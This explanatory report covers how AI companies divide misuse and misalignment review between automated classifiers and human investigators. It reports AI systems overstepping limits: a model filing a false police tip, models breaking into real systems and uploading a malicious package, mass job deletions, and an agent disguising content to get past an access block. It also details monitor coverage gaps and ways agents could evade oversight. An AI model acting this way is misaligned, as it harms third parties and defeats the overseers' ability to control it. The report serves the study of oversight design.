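# Dividing AI misuse and misalignment review between classifiers and human investigators

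## What is being reviewed, and why people cannot read it all

Companies that run large AI models monitor how people use them and what the models do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, scan customers' conversations with their models. They also scan agent runs, in which a model works through a task by itself, opening web pages, writing code and issuing commands. Software does nearly all of this scanning. A small number of employees review what the software flags, and some also look for problems it missed. How to split the work depends partly on staffing and cost. It also depends on what people do well and badly after a machine has sorted the material, which psychologists have studied for decades in cockpits, X-ray reading rooms and airport security lanes.

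The scanning serves two purposes. Misuse review checks whether a user is using a model for prohibited or harmful ends. Misalignment review checks whether the model itself acted against the intentions of its users or developer. The two kinds of review share many of the same tools, but the evidence tends to differ.

### Misuse and misalignment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh whose program called Claude to produce fake political news in Bengali. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024, and the operator intended them for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator rotated through 29 accounts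 to evade the platform's limits and detection. If spread evenly, that output comes to three or four batches per account, which is easy to miss. A reviewer would have to link the accounts to see how large the operation was and that one person ran it.

The misalignment example, a smaller case, dates from July 2026, when Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It submitted the form, although the page gave no description and the model had seen nobody. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model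 submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in their records marked as spam, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with several other unintended actions and rates the real-world impact of them all as minimal.

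The evidence in the Philadelphia case sat in a log for ten weeks, and nobody had hidden it. In misuse cases, an investigator usually has to piece together a user's intent from fragments, some in other accounts and some on other companies' platforms. A model under test, by contrast, leaves a continuous record of what it did and of the reasons it gave in its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it acts).

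The record itself can be long, and the reasons a model states in it can mislead. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported that the runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was inside a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic later ran new automated monitors over the transcripts. The monitors that relied on the chain of thought missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

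### Three jobs for people

"Human review" can mean at least three jobs, and they call for different skills and very different amounts of time.

The most common review task is judging an alert, a case that software has marked for further review. The reviewer must decide whether the flagged material breaches a written policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection on online platforms, describes these reviewers as often overwhelmed by the number of cases and by the difficulty of interpreting complex policies consistently. Even a short case can depend on how one word is interpreted. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred Haiku 4.5 from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal details and submitting anything destructive, but its instructions did not forbid it to submit a form. A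 reviewer checking the case against these prohibitions would have to decide whether an invented witness statement counts as "destructive", and could decide wrongly.

Investigating an actor or an incident is slower and has no fixed end. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, misuse investigators establish what the actor was doing and how, and work out who is behind it where the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they learned with governments and other companies when relevant. Much of the evidence can lie outside the conversations. Anthropic's investigators tied about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account partly because the sites shared hosting, and they noticed the coordination when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A ban requires far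 less investigation. When Anthropic studied the techniques of people it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, it used only the 832 accounts that had enough detail for a thorough assessment.

Investigating a model's behaviour can reverse a first impression. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of an exercise. Investigators then re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions; it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. By September, after this further work on the same transcript, the company had concluded that the behaviour reflected biased reasoning and recklessness, and that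 it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Searching for what nobody flagged is another kind of review, because it starts without a case. Anthropic first learned of a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative project. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a reviewer who had only one conversation and a policy might well have let it through. In the case of the break-ins, Anthropic's original search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff identified that set in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, which was by then seven months old.

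An investigator, in the broad sense, is anyone who examines cases that were flagged or that they chose themselves, and who decides or advises on what the cases mean.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

A classifier is any automated system that scores or labels traffic. It may be a small probe that reads a model's internal activity, or a full language model with a policy in its instructions. Misuse classifiers, as Anthropic describes its own, check what the user typed and the model's reply, either before or after the reply is delivered. A classifier that watches a model's own conduct is called a monitor. One monitor described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

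Many classifiers give each case a score, and the company picks a threshold above which a case becomes an alert. A case below the threshold is a cleared case, which no person normally sees. The example below uses invented round numbers to show the consequences.

Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and 100 of them are violations. The base rate, the share of conversations that are violations, is then one in 100,000, or 0.001%. If the classifier has a recall of 95%, it flags 95 of the 100 violations, and the five it misses are false negatives. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent conversations, which produces about 10,000 false positives.

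The day's alerts therefore number about 10,095, of which 95 are real. Precision, the share of alerts that are truly violating, is 95 divided by 10,095, or about 0.9%. In general,

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

Almost all of the alerts are false because innocent conversations outnumber violations by 100,000 to one. The classifier is still very good. It catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, so violations are about 940 times more common among its alerts than in the raw traffic. Catching all 100 violations would raise precision only to about 1%. To make even half the alerts real, the company would have to cut false positives to roughly one in 105,000 innocent conversations. Overall accuracy is no guide here, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999%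 of the time, more often than this one.

At four minutes per alert, reading a day's alerts takes 673 hours. That is 84 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks, each judging 120 alerts and finding, on average, about one real violation. Without the classifier, reading all ten million conversations at four minutes each would need more than 83,000 people a day.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The table shows four settings of the same classifier, again with invented figures.

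| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Alerts a day | Precision | Hours of reading | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 99% | 100,098 | 0.1% | 6,673 | 1 |
| Running example | 0.1% | 95% | 10,095 | 0.9% | 673 | 5 |
| High | 0.01% | 80% | 1,080 | 7.4% | 72 | 20 |
| Very high | 0.001% | 50% | 150 | 33% | 10 | 50 |

Moving from the running example to the high threshold saves about 600 hours of reading a day but misses 15 more violations, so catching each of those 15 takes about 40 hours. Moving from the running example to the low threshold instead would catch four more violations, at about 1,500 hours each. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what the violations are. Forty hours is much easier to justify for catching someone who is trying to make a biological weapon than for catching one more spam writer, so a company has reason to set different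 thresholds for different harms.

No real company could fill in every column of the table. Reviewers who judge every alert learn the precision, because they see which alerts were real, but not the recall, because the missed violations are among the cleared cases. In the running example, five of the nearly ten million cleared conversations are violations, or one in two million, so a modest random sample would almost certainly contain none of them. A company that raises its threshold will see the workload fall and the precision rise, which both look like progress, but it will not see the misses increase from five to 20.

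Some misses are also worse than others. If the 20 missed conversations belong to users whose other conversations raised alerts, an investigator may find most of them by following up on those users. If they share a method that the classifier cannot recognise, it will keep missing similar conversations every day at any reasonable threshold.

After the fourth break-in came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At four minutes each, which is far too short for a run that lasted a day, reading them would take 32 million hours, or a year's work for about 16,000 people. A first automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced the number to 9.2 million. Reading those would still have taken one person about 300 working years, and Anthropic had Claude do the second scan. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

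The share of AI activity that people need to review can be very small. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. That is about seven alerts a day, many of them caused by OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and a handful of people could study each one carefully. The low count does not show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, which is some reassurance about recall, but only for conduct that a person had already noticed. By October 2026, several automated layers came before any human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

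Three human weaknesses affect the review work that remains after filtering on this scale. Reviewers' attention lapses when only one of the 120 alerts in a shift is a real violation, and they may no longer be reading carefully when it comes up. They also either trust the classifier's verdict more than the evidence warrants or, after enough false alarms, dismiss its alerts. Their skill fades without practice, so investigators who leave routine cases to a classifier for long enough may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

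## How AI companies divide the review today

After the software's review, people at Anthropic and OpenAI do quite different work. Anthropic's misuse investigators build cases about users, sometimes with evidence from outside the company. Its researchers also read about 50 agent runs a week, looking for misbehaviour by its own models. At OpenAI, a suspicious run goes through several automated stages before it reaches employees, who may then have half an hour to decide whether to stop the agent's work.

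### Misuse review

When one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers checks a reply before the user sees it, the software alone determines whether the reply is sent, because a person couldn't review it fast enough. People decide afterwards what to do about the account or the wider operation.

Some cases reach investigators without passing through a classifier. Anthropic lists four sources of leads for its Threat Intelligence team: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available material. An operation that the classifiers cleared can therefore still reach an investigator, as the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic did.

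The company divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. It assigns the investigate step to "our investigators" and mostly writes "we" for the others, so it is unclear who approves a ban and when the enforcement team hands a case over.

Attribution depends on evidence that no single conversation contains. A group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 in its September 2026 case studies used Claude for espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Investigators found more than 20 target organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live attacks. They connected the group to Russian state espionage through its methods, its targets and a Russian-speaking operator's online handle. They said this attribution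 was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence.

A campaign's technical skill once helped investigators judge whether a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable guide, because AI lets one person run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators.

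The account holder may not be responsible for the misuse. In another group of cases, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an organisation's keys to an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack others. A reviewer who looked only at the account would have thought the attacks came from the key's rightful owner.

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so they are a poor guide to a typical week. They also don't show how many leads an investigator closes for each operation found.

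OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a misuse pipeline with two automated stages for biology, an especially dangerous subject. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides where the reply falls in a list of biological threats, and the system can block it. In June 2025, OpenAI said that a block also triggers automated review, and human review "when necessary". Running the fast classifier first saves computation, since most conversations have nothing to do with biology, but biology conversations that the classifier misses never reach the later stages.

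Google's guidance for developers who use its Gemini models also describes automated detection, after which authorised employees may assess what the software flagged. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group said it had combined analysts' own reading with analysis by language models to study how government-backed hackers and propaganda operations used Gemini. Here software helps with the investigation as well as the first sorting, but the analysts start from actors they already know about.

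### Reading conversations in groups

All of these pipelines can miss an operation if each of its conversations looks innocent on its own. Anthropic has two tools that let a person examine many conversations together.

The first is Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. Claude extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups too small to protect people's privacy and arranges the rest in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse from broad themes to narrow ones.

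Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer judging alerts one at a time would have missed the network. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic keeps the link between groups of conversations and the accounts behind them so that analysts can act on what they find, but it restricts who can see that link.

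The second tool is hierarchical summarisation, which Theodore Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025 as a way to monitor Claude's use of computers. A model summarises each interaction, and a further pass combines those summaries into an account of what a user is doing overall. The reviewer reads this account first and checks the original interactions when something looks wrong. This helps detect click farms, for example, where each click is harmless and only the volume reveals the purpose.

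Both tools reduce how much reviewers have to read, but they add another automated judgement. If the first summary of a conversation omits an important detail, later summaries can't restore it, and the reviewer has no reason to open the original. Grouping can also hide misuse, because a lone user with an unusual plan may fit no group or be placed in a large, innocent one. Clio is much better suited to finding a propagandist's 29 accounts than to finding one person who asks one dangerous question.

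### How Anthropic reviews its own models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for a misalignment pipeline as of April 2026. Two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 read records of what models had done for Anthropic's own staff. Because they read these records after the fact, they could flag an action but not prevent it.

The pipeline starts by selecting what to review. One monitor received only the model's output, including its reasoning. For most internal users, it covered all output with extended reasoning from the most common scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and 5% of such output from other traffic that showed signs of tool use.

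The other monitor also read the prompts. It covered a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold took an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, a further 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the first monitor had flagged. Agents act many times in a run. If a run has ten such exchanges and the monitor has a one-in-four chance of picking each, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one. Later exchanges also tend to include the earlier ones.

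The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read. The prompt-and-completion monitor flagged about 1%, up from 0.3% before Anthropic had it write out its reasoning ahead of its verdict. A second stage then filtered out common kinds of false alarm, which cut this monitor's flags by 95%, from about 1,000 to about 50 per 100,000 exchanges.

That is still too many for people to review if the traffic is heavy, so Anthropic again used hierarchical summarisation to select the most concerning of the remaining actions. A researcher received around 30 summaries a week from this monitor. Across both monitors, researchers read on the order of 50 runs a week in full or in part, and escalated some of them. Anthropic does not give the total volume of traffic, and it can't be calculated from the 30 summaries because the share of actions the summariser selects is unknown.

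The readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be untrustworthy. If each run takes half an hour to read, fifty runs a week take 25 hours, less than one full-time job. If each takes three hours, which is plausible for a task on which an agent spent a day, they take 150 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs.

The second stage also affects which kinds of misbehaviour people hear about. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both exchanges, but the second passed neither on, probably because Anthropic had built it to focus on the most serious risks. The company said it would have liked the pipeline to surface them, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted. Such a filter keeps the workload low, but researchers who see only its output may underestimate how common ordinary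 carelessness is.

After a researcher at Anthropic finds something strange, the process becomes fairly informal. Staff report it on the company's internal Slack and consider how much effort it deserves. A major problem may get a task force, as happened with reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it in training. A rare failure with no clear path to serious harm is less likely to be investigated. People do most of the research into incidents and hold at least some of their discussions in person, which Anthropic regards as a protection against a model tampering with staff messages. The company has not evaluated how good these investigations are. It expects them to catch blatant misalignment, but says they may not reliably catch subtler forms where the evidence is ambiguous.

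People also find problems without the monitors. Employees review code and research that a model produced, and outside users complain by email, on social media or with the thumbs-down button. The pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or most evaluations, so training had a separate monitoring system. For the key automated scorers in training and testing, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score.

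These numbers are from April. One change to one monitor had already more than tripled its flag rate, and a new model or heavier use of agents could change the figures by as much again. The number of runs that people read may have changed far less, since Anthropic can make the second stage stricter whenever the first flags more.

### How OpenAI's system changed between March and October 2026

In March, OpenAI's system had one main automated step, in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each coding agent's session within 30 minutes of its end (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, then reviewed the escalated cases. The system produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, or one for every 10,000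 to 100,000 runs.

Human follow-up that goes beyond confirming an alert can reveal a cause outside the model. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split one operation into small, harmless-looking steps before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

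OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring over the summer. The work had become more urgent after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new design starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

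By late October, OpenAI had given the stages names and numbers:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
- Human response follows the four layers.

In March, a model flagged a session and people investigated it. In October, two automated layers with "investigation" in their names came between the first reviewer and the people. Software appears to have taken over the early work of gathering the record, working out what the agent did and discarding false alarms. That work took skill, and it was also where employees in March saw ordinary cases directly.

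People still decide whether to stop a run. Under the August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A team that is still unsure is therefore expected to pause the run, whereas it could let the run continue if the rules required it to confirm the danger first.

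The half-hour limit is also short for reviewing a run that may contain many hours of actions, so the team will probably rely on what the automated investigators have already written. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert after monitoring has surfaced a concern. If both steps take their full time, an hour passes before the pause. That is early enough to interrupt most of a break-in like Anthropic's, where the runs involved 10 hours of work or more, but too late to stop a single destructive command.

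The new system also covers more traffic. In March, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its coding traffic at less than 0.1%, Tarre reported. Two outside testers later estimated lower coverage, after three weeks with access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's prompts (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). For the system as it stood in July, they estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for its internal Codex coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). Much of the difference from March arises because OpenAI had described coding agents in standard set-ups, while the testers also looked at other agents.

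Since August, OpenAI has required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all use that involves tools. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. With that much computing, OpenAI can automatically read more than any staff of reviewers could, which may explain why it has built extra layers of software between the first alert and its employees.

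### Agents that customers run

Customers' agents raise a further problem, because OpenAI does not know exactly what each customer wanted. OpenAI treats unauthorised acts by a model as a separate danger from malicious users, and its *path to astra* applies this to external use as well as internal development. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, in parallel with the internal arrangement, and that this takes significant computing power.

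Different people handle the last step, however. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop the conversation. An operator at the customer's company should then compare the agent's actions with its assigned task and review any changes already made. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that anyone broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed.

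This division makes some sense because only the customer knows whether it wanted the agent to delete a folder or send a file to a supplier. But the monitor's alert gives the customer only a category of concern and identifiers for the affected work, without a transcript or full investigation report. Sometimes even the category is missing, for instance when OpenAI has agreed not to keep the customer's data. The customer must then reconstruct the event from its own logs, if it kept any.

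A false alarm also does more harm here than inside OpenAI. The service offers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so the customer may lose the work in progress. Even when an alarm is correct, it may come too late, because the agent can finish an action before the monitor reviews it.

OpenAI can stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves context in certain ways that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Otherwise, the system still monitors and can send an alert, but the agent continues. This monitoring does not cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks apply there. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the system card's "all", unless Astra's customers cannot use tools through that interface or the two documents describe different dates.

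OpenAI also searches customers' conversations for misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance. In a method it published in January 2026, reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs in the user's reactions that something has gone wrong. The method relies on people reacting to bad help even when they have not noticed what was bad about it. It could find failures for which no classifier exists, but it is less likely to find them when an agent works unattended, because no user is there to react.

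### The pipelines compared

The table sets the main pipelines side by side. The last column gives the volumes in the companies' descriptions discussed above.

| Pipeline | First automated stage | Later automated stages | What people do | Stated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misuse | Classifiers check prompts and replies | Clio groups conversations; layered summaries | Investigate actors, attribute operations, follow outside leads | Selected cases only |
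| OpenAI, biological misuse, 2025 | Topic classifier | Reasoning model places the reply in a list of threats | Review when necessary | No case counts |
| Google, misuse of Gemini | Automated detection | Language models help analyse known actors | Assess flagged material, investigate actors | No case counts |
| Anthropic, own models, April 2026 | Two monitors flag 1.2% and about 1% of what they read | Filter removes 95% of the second monitor's flags; summariser picks the most concerning | Control researchers read runs and escalate some | About 30 summaries a week from one monitor; some 50 runs a week in all |
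| OpenAI, own coding agents, March 2026 | One reasoning model reads each finished session | None described | Two teams investigate escalated cases | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months |
| OpenAI, own models, August to October 2026 | Activation probes at every token | Reviewer, investigative agent, automated investigation | Respond; pause unless the alert is clearly false | Time limits and computing cost in the August account, no case counts |
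| OpenAI, customers' agents | Monitor reads reasoning and actions | Automatic stop for some requests | The customer's staff check the agent's work | No case counts |

The volumes are hard to compare across rows because the units differ. Anthropic's flag rates are per exchange or piece of output, its human workload is measured in whole runs, and OpenAI's March count is of conversations. A long run can produce many flagged exchanges, so Anthropic's 1% does not mean that one run in a hundred looked suspicious. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts also include red-team tests, which add to the reviewers' work but are not misbehaviour that arose in ordinary use.

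The misalignment rows also differ in how soon people see a case. Anthropic's researchers received a weekly selection and could, in principle, take time over it and compare cases. OpenAI's teams get a page about a single run, which may interrupt other work, and have a limited time to respond. A company may well need both arrangements, because a weekly selection is better for noticing slow changes in a model's behavior but comes too late to stop a run that is going wrong.

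### Figures that outsiders lack

Anthropic's April description of its monitors gives the number of runs that researchers read, but not how many researchers share them or how long each run takes to review. OpenAI's August account names the teams that respond to an alert but doesn't give their size. Neither reports how often two reviewers independently reach the same conclusion about the same case. If reviewers often disagree, the number of confirmed violations depends partly on who was on duty.

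Anthropic also does not report the precision of its alerts, meaning the share of its 50 weekly runs that turned out to contain real misbehaviour. The published numbers are consistent with 25 real cases a week, which would make the researchers' work similar to a detective's with a good tip, or with only one, which would make it more like an airport screener's. The training and shifts researchers need depend on which is true.

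Detailed accounts of single incidents fill part of the gap. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Outsiders can learn a good deal from such reports about what hard cases look like, but the reports are a weak guide to ordinary cases because, like Anthropic's misuse case studies, they were chosen for being interesting.

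Reviewers' accuracy matters beyond individual cases because companies also use monitoring to judge whether their models are improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and deployment among its methods, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. A fall in confirmed incidents from one model to the next could mean that the newer model behaves better, that the filter is stricter, or that reviewers have begun to dismiss alerts too readily. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how often reviewers overrule the software, and in which direction.

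## Which cases should be sent to a person

Once a classifier has scored the traffic, the company needs a deferral rule, which decides whether software settles a case or a person reviews it. The company could send people the cases the classifier is least sure about, the cases that would do the most harm if real, the cases least like anything the classifier has handled before, or the cases where a person's judgement would most improve the outcome. These four rules overlap, but they can select entirely different cases.

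Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of four invented cases. The first is a marketing message with a 50% chance of being spam. The second is a pupil's question about how anthrax spreads, with a one in 50,000 chance that the "pupil" is planning an attack. The third is an encoded file in a language that no reviewer reads. It resembles nothing in the classifier's training data, and the classifier gives it a 2% chance of being a violation. The fourth is a request for a script that logs in to a long list of servers. It has a 5% chance of being a violation, and a person could check whether the account belongs to the company that owns the servers.

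A company that sends a reviewer the most uncertain case would choose the marketing message. If it sent the most severe case, it would choose the anthrax question, and if it sent the most novel, it would choose the file. But the reviewer would probably do the most good by looking at the script.

### What a review is worth

To compare the cases, start with p, the probability that a case is a violation. Software acting alone can clear the case, which is a mistake with probability p, or act against it, which is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Let C_miss be the cost of clearing a real violation and C_false the cost of acting against an innocent user. If the software takes the cheaper option, the expected loss is

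automatic loss = min(p × C_miss, (1 − p) × C_false).

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer clears a share m of the real violations and acts against a share f of the innocent cases, the expected loss is

loss after review = p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false.

The company should send a case to a person when review lowers the expected loss by more than the reviewer's time costs. The table applies this rule to the four cases, with invented costs in a common unit and a review price of 5.

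| Case | p | C_miss | C_false | m | f | Automatic loss | Loss after review | Gain after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing message | 50% | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Anthrax question | 0.002% | 100,000 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.9 | −5.9 |
| Encoded file | 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 18.9 | −3.9 |
| Login script | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 47.5 | 12.4 | +30.1 |

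Only the script is worth a reviewer's time. Nobody can be sure about the marketing message, but a mistake would do so little harm that even a perfect reviewer wouldn't justify the expense. The anthrax question concerns a terrible harm, but pupils ask such questions constantly, so the chance that this one leads to an attack is very small. Review would be justified only if that chance rose to one in 10,000. Review would add little for the file, because a reviewer would find it almost as hard to judge as the classifier does.

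Reading some novel cases can still be useful, because an investigator who works out what the file does may discover a new method of misuse, and the company can then train the classifier to catch later examples. The calculation includes only the current case, so it undervalues such discoveries.

### Which scores fall in the band

Suppose every case has the script's costs and error rates: C_miss is 1,000, C_false is 50, m is 0.2, f is 0.05 and a review costs 5. The expected cost of reviewing a case, including the review itself, is then 7.5 + 197.5p. Clearing the case without review costs 1,000p, which is more than reviewing it once p is above 0.9%. Acting against it automatically costs 50 × (1 − p), which is less than reviewing it once p is above 17%. People should therefore review cases where p is between about 0.9% and 17%.

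Human review helps most at a probability of 4.8%, where clearing a case and acting on it have equal expected losses. In that sense, the company sends people the cases where it is least sure what to do. The classifier's uncertainty about the facts is greatest at 50%, far outside the review band.

Near-certain cases should not go to a reviewer, because the reviewer would mistakenly clear too many real violations. Take 1,000 cases that each have a 90% chance of being a violation. If the software acts against all of them, it wrongs 100 innocent users, at a cost of 5,000. A reviewer would correctly clear 95 of those users but would also clear 180 of the 900 real violations, at a cost of 180,000. Cheaper review would barely change this. Even if review were free, only cases with a 0.3% to 19% chance of being a violation would be worth sending to a person. The price of review mainly affects the lower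 limit of that range, while the upper limit is set by how often the reviewer misses violations.

The table shows how far the band moves when one figure changes.

| Change | Cases to send to a person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 17% |
| Reviewer misses 40% of violations instead of 20% | 1.2% to 9.5% |
| Review costs 20 instead of 5 | 2.8% to 11% |
| A miss costs 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 0.09% to 2.1% |
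| A wrongful action costs 5,000 instead of 50 | 24% to 96% |

m could double to 0.4 when real violations are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. The band would then narrow by nearly half. Worse reviewers should get fewer cases, and most of the cases they lose are those with higher scores.

At the top of the original band, five in six of the users the software automatically acts against are innocent. That might be tolerable if the software only withholds one reply, but it is very hard to defend if it closes an account. The last row of the table shows that when a wrongful action does serious harm, most of the high-scoring cases go back to people for review. A company therefore needs a separate band for each action it might take, even when one classifier supplies all the scores.

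In the running example, an average alert has a 0.9% chance of being real, almost exactly at the lower edge of the band, so reading it would barely be worth the time. A company that keeps the classifier's scores could skip the lower-scoring alerts and spend the time on higher-scoring ones.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an item. The system rejects the item when the probability of its most likely category falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents more errors, but it also rejects more items that the system would have classified correctly.

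*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, which assumes that the reviewer is equally good at all the rejected cases. With the figures above, a perfect reviewer would cost 5 per case, and the band would run from 0.5% to 90%. If the reviewer misses a fifth of violations, the top of the band falls to 17%. A company that set its thresholds by Chow's rule and ignored reviewers' errors would send people many cases where review would make the outcome worse.

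*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduces learning to defer, which replaces Chow's fixed penalty for deferring with the expected loss of the person who would decide instead. It proves that Chow's rule is the special case in which that loss is constant. In the paper's example, a classifier is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the classifier should decide even though it is uncertain. It should also send the doctor cases about which it is fairly confident if the doctor knows the illness involved well. The simplest method in the paper sets two thresholds on an existing classifier's score and defers every case between them, as the band above does.

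Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad, a case should go to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They also showed why a company may do badly if it trains the classifier first and adds this rule later. In their example, a simple classifier is used on two groups of cases, and an expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the classifier is trained without taking the expert into account, it fits neither group. Training it to fit only the smaller group would work better, because the expert can handle the rest.

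Their solution gives the classifier one more possible answer, "defer", and trains it on past cases for which both the truth and the expert's verdict are known. If q(answer) is the probability that the classifier assigns to an answer, the training loss for one case is

−log q(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer).

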